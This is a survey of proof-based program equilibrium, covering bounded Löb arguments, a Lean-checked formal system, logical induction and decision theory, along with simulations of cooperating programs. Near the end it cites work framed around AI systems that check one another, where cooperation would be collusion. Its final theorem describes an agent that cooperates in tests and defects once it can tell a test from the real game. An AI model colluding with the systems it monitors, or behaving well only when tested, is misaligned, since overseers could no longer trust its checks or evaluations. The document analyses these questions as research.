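DupocBot is FairBot with a limit on the length of the proofs it can find. CupodBot has the same kind of limit, but it cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. If the formal system is sound, CupodBot never defects against a program that cooperates with it. The limit can change the outcome even against the simplest opponents. CupodBot(10) cooperates with DefectBot because ten characters are too few for a proof that DefectBot defects, while CupodBot(10⁹) defects because a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, is more than enough.

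Two copies of DupocBot(*k*) defect if *k* is too small for any useful proof. To show that they cooperate if *k* is large enough, Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let p(*k*) be a statement about the number *k*, such as "two copies of DupocBot(*k*) cooperate". If the system proves, for every *k*, that □ₖp(*k*) → p(*k*), then it also proves p(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold. DupocBot meets this condition because if p(*k*) has a proof of length up to *k*, both copies find it and cooperate.

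The proof uses a self-referential statement ψ(*k*), which says "if ψ(*k*) has a short proof, then p(*k*)". A *short* proof may be considerably longer than the number of digits in *k*, but must be much shorter than *k* itself. The argument goes like this:

1. Suppose ψ(*k*) has a short proof. The system can check it, so it also has a somewhat longer proof of the statement "ψ(*k*) has a short proof".
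2. Combining the two proofs gives a proof of p(*k*). If *k* is large enough, its total length is less than *k*.
3. So p(*k*) is true, because □ₖp(*k*) → p(*k*).
4. Lines 1 to 3 show that if ψ(*k*) has a short proof, then p(*k*). This is what ψ(*k*) says, so the system has proved ψ(*k*) for every large enough *k*.
5. The proof in line 4 has a fixed length. To apply it to a particular *k*, we only have to add a few lines containing the digits of *k*. So if *k* is large enough, ψ(*k*) has a short proof.
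6. By lines 1 to 3, p(*k*) is true.

The threshold comes from the words "large enough" in lines 2 and 5. Increasing *k* greatly raises the programs' limit but hardly lengthens the argument, because a number like 10¹² takes only 13 digits to write. Once *k* is large enough, the whole argument fits within the limit.

Critch's paper also covers programs that are not copies of each other and have different limits. It calls a program *fair* if the program cooperates whenever there is a proof within its limit that the opponent cooperates. The limit has to increase with the length of the opponent's code, since a proof about a long program may have to be long. Under some technical conditions, any two fair programs cooperate with each other if both their limits are above a certain threshold.

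### The missing threshold and the repaired proof

Nobody has calculated the threshold, which Levine lists as an open problem. It depends on how long the fixed argument is in a particular formal system, how that system encodes programs as numbers, and how much longer it takes to prove that a proof exists than to write the proof. A good first step would be to take two specific programs and a weak formal system, and use a computer to find the smallest *k* at which the programs cooperate.

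Levine wants to derive an explicit threshold from "the repaired cooperation argument". The AI model GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in Critch's published proof while checking this open problem for Levine, and it proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in July 2026.

Levine's open problem suggests what the correction was, because it requires one to first "establish the internal domination required by Critch's bounded Löb theorem". The 2016 version of the theorem assumes that the limit grows faster than the length of certain proofs, which makes the inequalities in lines 2 and 5 true for large *k*. But the argument takes place inside the formal system, and a system can't always prove a true inequality of this kind. The corrected theorem therefore probably requires that the system itself can prove that the limit grows faster.

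The result about DupocBot still holds after the correction. Duclaux and colleagues proved a version of the bounded theorem in Lean and used it to prove that two copies of DupocBot(*k*) cooperate for every large enough *k*. Critch and colleagues had assumed that the number of symbols needed to prove that a proof exists is proportional to the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound, in which that number grows at most like the 16th power of the length. This bound is enough because the argument only uses it for proofs that are very short compared with *k*.

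The weaker bound doesn't give a practical threshold. If the short proof has about as many symbols as *k* has binary digits, the bound for proving that it exists is about (log₂ *k*)¹⁶, ignoring constants. This falls below *k* only when *k* exceeds about 3 × 10³². Two copies of DupocBot may well cooperate at much smaller limits, but this proof doesn't show that they do.

### A formal system checked in Lean

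Critch and colleagues list properties that the formal system should have, without choosing a particular system. Duclaux and colleagues specify a system, S, which consists of PA, two new symbols for the actions C and D, and an axiom that either C stands for 0 and D for 1, or the reverse. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it.

The Lean development has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems. AI agents built on Claude models wrote most of it in about two months. Lean checks every step, so a reader doesn't have to trust the agents, but does have to check that ten definitions describe the intended programs and formal system. About 96,000 of the lines prove the bound on how many symbols S needs to show that a proof exists.

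These arguments are easy to get wrong, so checking them by computer is useful. The program DIMCID defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. Critch and colleagues wrote that it cooperates with CooperateBot, but Duclaux and colleagues showed that it defects against every opponent once its proof-search limit is large enough. If DIMCID finds a proof of the implication, it defects, so "I cooperate" is false and the implication is true. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, the proof therefore exists, whatever the opponent does. The proof is spurious, like the one in the five-and-ten problem.

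### A program against its mirror image

Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove that CupodBot does, but CupodBot cooperates only if its search for a proof that DupocBot defects fails, and it is hard to prove that a search will fail. Duclaux and colleagues solved the problem by showing how the two outputs are related before working out either one.

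Their method is *transposition*, which means replacing every C with D and every D with C:

1. Transposing a proof in S gives another valid proof of the same length. The axioms of PA don't mention C or D, and the axiom about the two actions has the same meaning after the swap.
2. Transposing a program, including the statements it tries to prove, gives its mirror image. The mirror image of DupocBot(*k*) is CupodBot(*k*).
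3. If a program searches for a proof of some statement, its mirror image searches for a proof of the transposed statement. By line 1, either both searches succeed or both fail. So if we transpose both players in a game, we also transpose both outputs.
4. Suppose a program plays against its own mirror image. Transposing both players turns each into the other, so it only swaps their places. By line 3, it also transposes both outputs. This is possible only if one program returns C and the other returns D.

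DupocBot and CupodBot therefore return opposite outputs. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it returns D and CupodBot returns C. With the payoffs used here, DupocBot gets 5 and CupodBot gets 0. The result holds for every *k*, however small, because the argument doesn't require a proof to fit within the limit.

DupocBot looks for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot looks for a proof that DupocBot defects. These statements are transposes of each other, so either both programs find a proof or neither does. If both did, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect, and S would have proved two false statements. So neither finds a proof, and by default DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Both statements are therefore true, but neither has a proof of length up to *k*.

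Two copies of DupocBot defect when *k* is very small and cooperate when it is large enough. By transposition, two copies of CupodBot cooperate when *k* is very small and defect when it is large enough. CupodBot cooperates by default, but with a large enough *k* it can prove that its copy will defect, so it defects too. The outputs then provably match, but neither program cooperates, so proof-searching programs do not all cooperate with their own copies as FairBot does.

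The result depends on S treating C and D identically. In a system that writes one action with more symbols than the other, a proof and its transpose could have different lengths, so for some values of *k* only one of the two searches might succeed. Duclaux and colleagues avoid this problem by counting every symbol equally and including the axiom about the actions in both orders. The programs also must not refer to the payoffs, because swapping C and D changes the payoffs.

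### Whether different cooperative programs cooperate with each other

FairBot removes the need for exact copies, but players must still choose among several programs of this kind. If those programs defected against each other, the players would be no better off than with two differently written versions of CliqueBot.

Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, studies four programs that cooperate with their own copies: DupocBot, PrudentBot, CIMCIC and ε-grounded FairBot. CIMCIC cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". ε-grounded FairBot, Oesterheld's program from 2019, cooperates with probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its action. Like Barasz and colleagues, Oesterheld mostly ignores limits on proof length. Apart from one restriction on PrudentBot, any two of the four programs cooperate with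 each other. CliqueBot doesn't cooperate with any of them.

The proof for DupocBot and ε-grounded FairBot resembles the one for two FairBots. If PA proves that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, DupocBot cooperates. If DupocBot cooperates, ε-grounded FairBot does too, because it either cooperates outright or copies DupocBot. So if PA proves that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, it does cooperate, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

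The restriction on PrudentBot is necessary because ε-grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld therefore changes PrudentBot's second test to require a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If ε is 0.1, ε-grounded FairBot defects against DefectBot 90% of the time. If θ is 0.8, ε-grounded FairBot passes the test, and both programs cooperate and get 3. If θ is 0.95, it fails, so PrudentBot defects and ε-grounded FairBot cooperates 10% of the time. PrudentBot then gets 1.4 on average and ε-grounded FairBot gets 0.9. A slightly stricter test can therefore make both players lose most of the benefit of cooperation.

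Some combinations of programs fail to cooperate even without randomness. Duclaux and colleagues include a program called TitForTatBot, which simulates its opponent against CooperateBot and cooperates if the opponent does. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, so TitForTatBot defects against PrudentBot, and PrudentBot defects in return. Both get 1, although each would cooperate with its own copy. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot because it loses nothing in that game by doing so, but this lowers its payoff against TitForTatBot. Neither rule is obviously the mistake, so designers who want their programs to cooperate may have to agree on how a program should treat opponents that always cooperate.

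Limits on proof length cause another difficulty for PrudentBot. Without a limit, it can use PA+1 to prove that a search through PA fails. If all the programs search the same system up to the same limit *k*, PrudentBot has to prove in at most *k* symbols that another search of up to *k* symbols fails.

No system can prove what a different program will do in every case. For example, a program could search for a proof, of length up to *k*, that it will defect, then cooperate if it finds one and defect otherwise, much like an agent that follows the diagonal rule. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate, and the proven statement would be false. In a sound system, the search therefore fails and the program defects. The statement "this program defects" is then true but has no proof of length up to *k*.

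It might still be possible in the cases that PrudentBot needs. That depends on how many symbols S needs to prove that it contains no contradiction of length up to *n*. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that this number grows at least as fast as some fixed positive power of *n*, but nobody knows whether about *n* symbols are enough. So we know only that the limited version of PrudentBot reaches either mutual cooperation or mutual defection against each of its own copy, DupocBot and CIMCIC. Giving the second test a much longer limit should avoid the problem, because a long enough proof can check every candidate proof in the other search one by one.

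In their main table, Duclaux and colleagues compare 78 pairings of twelve programs. They proved the outcomes of 69, and the same open question affects the other 9.

They also tested which programs would become common in a population. They took eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot, TitForTatBot and the two constant programs, and gave each a random initial share of the population. A program's share grew if its average payoff was above the population's. All 1,000 simulated populations reached full cooperation, and DupocBot survived in every one. These simulations assumed that DupocBot fails to find the proofs whose length is unknown. When they assumed instead that it finds them, 959 populations reached full cooperation, and the other 41 were still defecting when the simulation ended. These results depend on which programs are included, and PrudentBot was not.

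### Simulation as a rival method

A simulating program doesn't need a formal system or Löb's theorem. According to Levine, its supporters argue that this makes it more robust and easier to understand. The average number of simulations when two ε-grounded FairBots play each other also follows directly from ε, whereas nobody knows how long a proof DupocBot needs.

But the simulator is less safe. DupocBot never cooperates with DefectBot, while an ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with it with probability ε. With the payoffs used here, a defector facing this FairBot gets 5ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε on average. Mutual cooperation gives 3, so cooperation is stable only if ε is at most one half. A smaller ε lowers the defector's average payoff, but the simulations take longer because each one is less likely to be the last.

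Oesterheld argued in 2019 that simulation takes less computation than searching for proofs. Critch and colleagues reply that a proof-searching program could be faster if it first tried the statements most likely to resolve the circular dependence between the two players. For two DupocBots, for example, it could start with "both of us cooperate" and apply Löb's theorem. Critch and colleagues assume for simplicity that DupocBot goes through every string of characters in alphabetical order, but a practical program would search more efficiently.

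As written, DupocBot is far too slow to run with any useful limit, so Duclaux and colleagues worked out what their proof-searching programs do by proving theorems about them instead of running them. DupocBot's slowness is also a problem for a simulator that meets it. An ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.1 has to run DupocBot's entire search nine times out of ten, so the proof that the two cooperate assumes that the simulator has much more computing power than it would need against its own copy.

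## When no proof is found

An agent may run out of time to find a proof that A() = B() and still have to choose. It may still have good reason to expect the outputs to match, perhaps because most similar pairs of programs have matched. It can then assign a probability to the match. A proof is the limiting case where that probability is 1.

### How probable a match has to be

An evidential reasoner in the Prisoner's Dilemma needs two probabilities. Let *c* be the probability that the opponent cooperates if the agent cooperates, and *d* the probability that the opponent defects if the agent defects. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating is worth 3*c* and defecting is worth 5(1 − *d*) + *d* = 5 − 4*d*. The agent therefore cooperates if

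3*c* + 4*d* > 5.

If a match is equally likely whichever action the agent takes, *c* and *d* are equal, and the condition reduces to the earlier threshold of 5/7.

| What the agent believes | *c* | *d* | Cooperating is worth | Defecting is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The outputs provably match | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| A match is 99% likely, whatever the agent does | 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.97 | 1.04 |
| A match is 5/7 likely, whatever the agent does | 0.71 | 0.71 | 2.14 | 2.14 |
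| The opponent cooperates, whatever the agent does | 1 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

In the top two rows, a proof adds almost nothing to a credence of 0.99. But an agent that is 99% sure of a match can also be in the situation of the bottom row. Suppose it is certain that its opponent will cooperate and 99% sure that it will cooperate itself. The outputs then match with probability 0.99, but defecting would give it a payoff of 5. A proof of A() = B() rules out this case, because it makes both *c* and *d* equal to 1 for an agent that can't yet prove what it will do.

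A decision based on a proof is also less sensitive to the stakes. If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator rises from 5 to 500, an agent with a credence of 0.99 values cooperating at 2.97 and defecting at 5.99, so it defects. An agent with a proof still compares 3 with 1, so it cooperates. Proofs can also be combined without losing certainty. But if an argument for a match has 34 independent steps, each 99% likely to be right, the chance that all are right is just under 5/7.

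The agent might not estimate *c* and *d* directly. Treutlein considers a model in which some agents use the same decision procedure and the rest choose independently. In the game here, suppose the opponent uses the agent's procedure with probability *s*, and otherwise cooperates with probability *r* whatever the agent does. The agent should then cooperate if *s* > (1 + *r*)/(3 + *r*). This threshold is 1/3 if independent opponents always defect and 1/2 if they always cooperate, so a better than even chance of meeting the same procedure is always enough. Treutlein doubts that the other group's choices are independent, because an agent that cooperates might take its own choice as a sign that dissimilar agents will defect. Treutlein also proves that if all the choices are independent, even superrational players can reach only Nash equilibria, which here means mutual defection.

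### Uncertainty about what a program returns

To use these formulas, the agent needs sensible probabilities for statements that mathematics has already settled. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a computer whose program we know but whose output we don't. We may be unsure of the output because the input came from a coin toss we didn't see, or because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even and we haven't done the calculation. Uncertainty about the digit is *logical uncertainty*, and we can reduce it just by thinking.

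The ordinary laws of probability don't allow uncertainty about a statement that can be proved or disproved from axioms the agent is certain of. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. For example, every true statement about a digit of π follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so a perfect Bayesian who is certain of the axioms is also certain of the digit. For the same reason, a perfect Bayesian would give A() = B() a probability of 1 or 0 from the start, provided that both programs halt.

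Garrabrant and colleagues propose *logical induction*, which treats probabilities as prices in a market. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents stands for a probability of 70%. A theorem prover slowly adds to the list of proved statements, while programs called *traders* buy and sell shares based on the prices. The prices meet the *logical induction criterion* if no trader that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. They give an algorithm that finds such prices.

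Traders can profit without knowing which statements are true. If a share in "A() = C" and a share in "A() = D" together cost $1.30, a trader can make money by selling both, because at most one will pay out.

Suppose a program can quickly write down an endless list of pairs of computations, A₁ and B₁, A₂ and B₂ and so on, and each pair has provably equal outputs. Then the market price of "Aₙ() = Bₙ()" on day *n* approaches $1 as *n* grows, even if the proof is far too long for the theorem prover to reach by day *n*. Otherwise, a trader could buy a share whenever the price was below, say, 95 cents, and wait for the proof before buying the next. Each purchase would earn at least 5 cents, so the trader would make unlimited profits if the price kept returning to that level.

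The market can also price statements about itself, such as "the price of this sentence on day *n* is below 50 cents". If traders could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell otherwise, no price would be stable. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require traders to change their orders gradually as prices change, which guarantees that a stable price exists.

The guarantee for the list of pairs holds only in the long run, but an agent in a one-shot game has just one pair. The market may misprice the first million pairs, and no program can calculate in general how long the market will take to improve. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm's running time as "abysmal" and have no way to direct the algorithm towards a particular question, such as whether this opponent's output matches the agent's.

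### Bets on actions that the agent doesn't take

A market of this kind could replace the proofs of "agent() = a implies world() = u" in Slepnev's algorithm. The agent would estimate the expected value of world() given that agent() = a, and take the action with the highest estimate. Suppose the market's probabilities are 0.45 that both programs return C, 0.45 that both return D, and 0.05 for each mixed result. Given that the agent cooperates, the probability that the opponent does too is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. Cooperating then has an expected value of 2.7 and defecting 1.4, so the agent cooperates without proving either implication.

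Experience corrects such estimates only for the action the agent takes. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows this with the five-and-ten problem. One trader starts with most of the market's money and makes two conditional bets, which are void if their condition is false. It bets that the agent will get a utility of 5 if it takes the $5 bill and, say, 0 if it takes the $10 bill. Because the trader has so much money, its bets set the prices, and the agent takes the $5 bill. The first bet is right and the second is void, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bets in every later round.

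This is the probabilistic counterpart of a spurious proof. A commenter points out that proofs can fix this case, since the agent can easily prove what each bill leads to. The fix requires a market that follows the rules of propositional logic and gives every proved statement a probability of 1. But an agent uses probabilities mainly when it can't prove what its actions lead to.

Another commenter suggested giving other traders enough money to keep the probability of every action above some minimum. That doesn't work either, because a trader loses money on a conditional bet only if the agent sometimes takes the action, whatever its market probability was beforehand.

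Garrabrant and colleagues expect a logical inductor's conditional beliefs to be reasonable while a question is still open, but they acknowledge that they have no theorem that guarantees it.

### Occasional random actions

An agent can collect evidence about every action by sometimes choosing at random, which is called *ε-exploration*. In the last example, the wealthy trader then loses money whenever the agent happens to take the $10 bill, so the trader's bets stop controlling the prices. As a result, the agent takes the $10 bill in all but a small fraction of rounds.

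One problem is that some actions are disastrous even if taken only once. Accidental actions can also be misleading, as in the cosmic-ray example, because a predictor can foresee a deliberate choice but may not foresee a random one.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* illustrates this with a predictor that has the same beliefs as the agent. The agent keeps the bill it takes and also gets a large bonus if the predictor expected it to take the $5 bill. Suppose the bonus is $100 times the probability that the predictor gave to the $5 bill, and that the agent takes its less usual bill 1% of the time:

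| The agent's usual choice | Bonus | Total with the $5 bill | Total with the $10 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 bill | $99 | $104 | $109 |
| $10 bill | $1 | $6 | $11 |

Taking the $10 bill earns the agent $5 more in either row, so it learns to take that bill and usually ends up with $11 instead of $104. It never learns from the random rounds that its usual choice determines the bonus.

The same thing happens in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that tries to imitate the agent. If the agent starts by cooperating, the opponent predicts this and cooperates too. When the agent defects at random, the opponent fails to predict it, so the agent gets 5. The outputs match in 99% of rounds, but the agent is in the bottom row of the first table, where *d* is 0. The agent learns to defect, the opponent learns to expect this, and both end up with 1. A proof that the two outputs match would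 also apply to deliberate defection, so it would have kept the agent from learning to defect.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, 2023) also has agents learn by trial, over a series of decision problems that includes bets on digits of π and games against other agents. An agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that yield the high rewards they predict. Oesterheld proves a *folk theorem* about the strategies such agents can settle on when they play one another. Folk theorems usually allow many outcomes, so this kind of learning need not lead to cooperation.

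### Updateless agents without a usable starting point

An agent that explores at random also has no reason to keep a commitment that would have helped it in a different situation. In the post's other obstacle, the agent knows a secret bit that a powerful predictor doesn't. When the bit is 1, the agent gets a large reward, say $100, if the predictor expects it to take the $5 bill when the bit is 0. The best policy is to take the $10 bill when the bit is 1 and the $5 bill when it is 0, which brings $110 or $5, an average of $57.50. But when the bit is 1, the agent's action doesn't affect the prediction about the other case, and when the bit is 0, the $100 isn't available. The agent therefore learns to take the $10 bill every time, for an average of $10. The post compares this to poker, where players give up some money so that their actions don't reveal their cards.

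An updateless agent solves problems like this by choosing the policy that looks best from its starting beliefs. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask when such an agent doesn't want to modify itself. They first assume that utility depends only on the agent's outward behavior. An agent that chooses its whole policy in a single calculation then never strictly prefers to modify itself. But they consider it unrealistic to choose a whole policy at once, because a powerful agent can't work out in advance what it will do in every situation.

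An agent that decides one situation at a time may fail to coordinate with itself, like Dai's two copies. Demski and colleagues imagine an agent that twice chooses between a red and a green button. It doesn't remember the first choice, but it knows which try it is on. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing for pressing one of each. If it treats its other choice as independent of the current one, it presses green only if it thinks the probability that the other choice is green is above 1/3. Otherwise it presses red, so it may press red both times and get $5 instead of $10.

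Demski and colleagues need stronger assumptions to prove that this kind of agent also doesn't modify itself. One is that the agent is certain its other choices follow its own decision rule, although it doesn't know what those choices will be. This resembles a proof of output equality, which also relates two choices without revealing either. They are less comfortable with another assumption, that the agent values "whatever turns out to be best" as highly as the best action. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

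The argument is harder to extend to agents with logical uncertainty because a logical inductor's starting beliefs can be almost anything, so a policy that looked best at the start could be absurd. The agent should therefore use what it has since worked out, but doing so sometimes loses the benefits of being updateless.

Demski and colleagues want an agent to learn from its observations exactly when the predictor takes them into account. They illustrate this with a version of Dai's coin-toss problem, in which the predictor asks for $10 on heads and, on tails, gives the agent $100 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The coin's bias is unknown, but the agent first sees some practice tosses. If the prediction is about what the agent would do after these particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the chance of heads and pay if it is below 10/11. If the prediction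 averages over every series of practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the tosses and treat the coin as fair.

Nobody has shown how to do this for conclusions the agent reaches by thinking. Practice tosses are clear-cut observations, but it is hard to say what an agent observes when its beliefs change after a long calculation. Demski and colleagues suggest treating the agent's complete list of probabilities as the observation. A sentence that states this list is longer than any sentence on it, so a logical inductor has no useful beliefs about such sentences. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat adds rules for these long sentences so that each day's change of prices becomes an ordinary Bayesian update on the new list. The rules still allow an agent to be certain that tomorrow's prices will equal today's, which is plainly wrong. Demski and colleagues conjecture that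 further rules of this kind would be enough.

### Agreeing about mathematics and disagreeing about matches

Two agents can agree on everything provable and still disagree about whether their choices are linked. Suppose A and B can read each other's code but can't work out what it returns, so each relies on rules of thumb learned from other programs. If they disagree about the result of a long calculation, one of them is wrong and will eventually find out. But suppose A believes "if I cooperated, B would defect", while B's rules of thumb suggest that B would cooperate if A did. A defects, so neither belief is tested. The two can miss out on cooperation repeatedly without either making an error that experience would correct.

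The same can happen with logical inductors. The market rewards traders for predicting what turns out to be provable, so conditional prices can vary where the condition is false. Two markets that start with different traders could reach the same price for every provable statement and still assign different values to cooperating.

There are reasons to expect some agreement. Each choice tests one conditional belief. A few efficient methods may also be the best way to predict programs in general, and if so, most capable agents would discover them. Agents that think alike about such matters cooperate more easily and may do better as a result, although habits that help them deal with neighbours may not help with an agent they never meet. However, more complex programs can interact in many more ways, and the number of possible interactions may grow much faster than the agents' experience of them.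 Nobody has established empirically how much agreement to expect.

Talking may not settle the disagreement. If A announces "I will cooperate if you send the number 7", B learns for certain that A's program produces this message. But B still has only its own rules of thumb for judging what A would do after receiving a 7 or an 8.

An agent that doesn't yet act on proofs must first decide whether to become a FairBot and rely on Löb's theorem for cooperation. That decision depends on how it expects others to respond to its new program, and those expectations are also untested. If it rewrites only part of itself, it also has to guess how its remaining rules of thumb will affect the part that searches for proofs. Proof-based cooperation may still be a natural choice for agents to converge on, because agents with very different habits of thought can all check the same proof.

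### Scores for the similarity of two programs

An agreed measure of similarity would give agents a common starting point. According to *Logical Correlation*, no established measure exists, and the post tries two. It treats each program as a series of states of a tape, the last of which is the output. For two programs, let *D* be the distance between their outputs, and let *S* be the sum of the differences between their earlier states, with states further from the end counting for less. The score is

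*D* + 1 − e^(−*S*),

and a lower score means greater similarity. Two programs with the same output and identical states score 0. If the outputs are equal and the discounted differences add up to 2, the score is about 0.86. Different steps alone can never raise the score to 1, so the output counts for more than the route to it.

This score wrongly rates a program as very different from its mirror image, which moves left wherever the original moves right. The post therefore tries a more elaborate score, which measures how much each cell of the tape contributes to a chosen bit of the output, then rearranges one program's cells to match the other's as closely as possible. This handles mirror images, but it can also make quite dissimilar programs look alike. It still treats two programs as different if one works out the left half of the answer first and the other starts with the right half.

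Other measures have drawbacks too. *Bisimilarity*, a standard notion in computer science, gives only a yes or a no. *Mutual information*, which measures how much the states of one program reveal about those of the other, requires many runs on varied inputs. Comparing causal diagrams of the two programs is another option, but the post doesn't develop this idea. A commenter questions whether the measure should be a distance, because ordinary correlations can be negative. An opponent that always returns the opposite of the agent's output is as informative as a copy, but a distance would place it far from the agent.

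Even with a perfect score of this type, the agent would still need the probabilities *c* and *d*, and nobody has said how to turn a distance into them. Both of the post's scores also require running the programs, and by the time they have run, the agent has already made its choice.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) avoids the problem by assuming that the players receive a possibly noisy number that measures how different their policies are. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a policy can cooperate if the difference is below a threshold and defect if it is above. Two such policies can cooperate in equilibrium, because a player who switched to a more selfish policy would increase the difference and lose the other's cooperation. Policies that always defect, even against exact copies, also form an equilibrium.

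### Experiments with partial information

Duclaux and colleagues studied agents that know something about their opponent's program but can't read it. They have in mind AI systems that are supposed to check one another, where cooperation would be collusion. Their setting combines proofs with probabilities. Each program receives a list of programs its opponent might be, with a probability for each, and works out separately how to respond to each candidate. It cooperates if the candidates it would cooperate with have a total probability of at least α, its *caution level*.

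Suppose a version of DupocBot with α = 0.8 assigns a probability of 0.6 to its opponent being another DupocBot, 0.25 to TitForTatBot and 0.15 to DefectBot. It finds proofs that the first two would cooperate with it. Their probabilities add up to 0.85, which is above α, so it cooperates. If the opponent is DefectBot, this version of DupocBot gets the worst payoff. Unlike the original DupocBot, it can cooperate without a proof that its actual opponent will cooperate.

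The experiments used the eight programs from the population simulations described earlier, with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1 in place of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Duclaux and colleagues assigned higher probabilities to programs closer to the true opponent, using two measures of distance. The behavioral distance is the number of opponents against which two programs act differently. The syntactic distance is the number of edits needed to turn one program's code into the other's, relative to the length of the code.

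They measured *transparency* as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes. It is 0 if the information removes none of it and 1 if it identifies the opponent exactly. They tried 101 levels of transparency and nine levels of caution. For each combination, they calculated all the equilibria and repeated the population simulations.

| Caution level α | Lowest transparency for full cooperation, behavioral distance | Lowest transparency for full cooperation, syntactic distance |
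|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at these thresholds is abrupt. With α = 0.8 and the behavioral distance, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48 an equilibrium with full cooperation appears, and every simulated population reached it. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level, but no simulated population ended in it once full cooperation was possible. Below the threshold, populations settled on defection, except in three narrow ranges where they kept cycling and cooperated about a fifth of the time.

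Programs that require certainty (α = 1) cooperate fully only if they can identify exactly which program they face, but less cautious programs need much less information. These thresholds come from eight hand-picked programs and two invented distances. They also depend on the assumption, shared with the earlier simulations, that DupocBot fails to find the proofs of unknown length. If it does find them, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but in some cases cooperation also appears at low transparency, then disappears and returns as transparency increases.

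A theorem in the same paper doesn't depend on these choices. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent and takes any action the player likes. Then deterministic programs can reach only the equilibria of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. For example, a player might learn about its opponent by watching it in a set of tests. If the opponent can tell the tests from the real game, it can cooperate in every test and defect in the real game, so good test results are no reason to cooperate with it.
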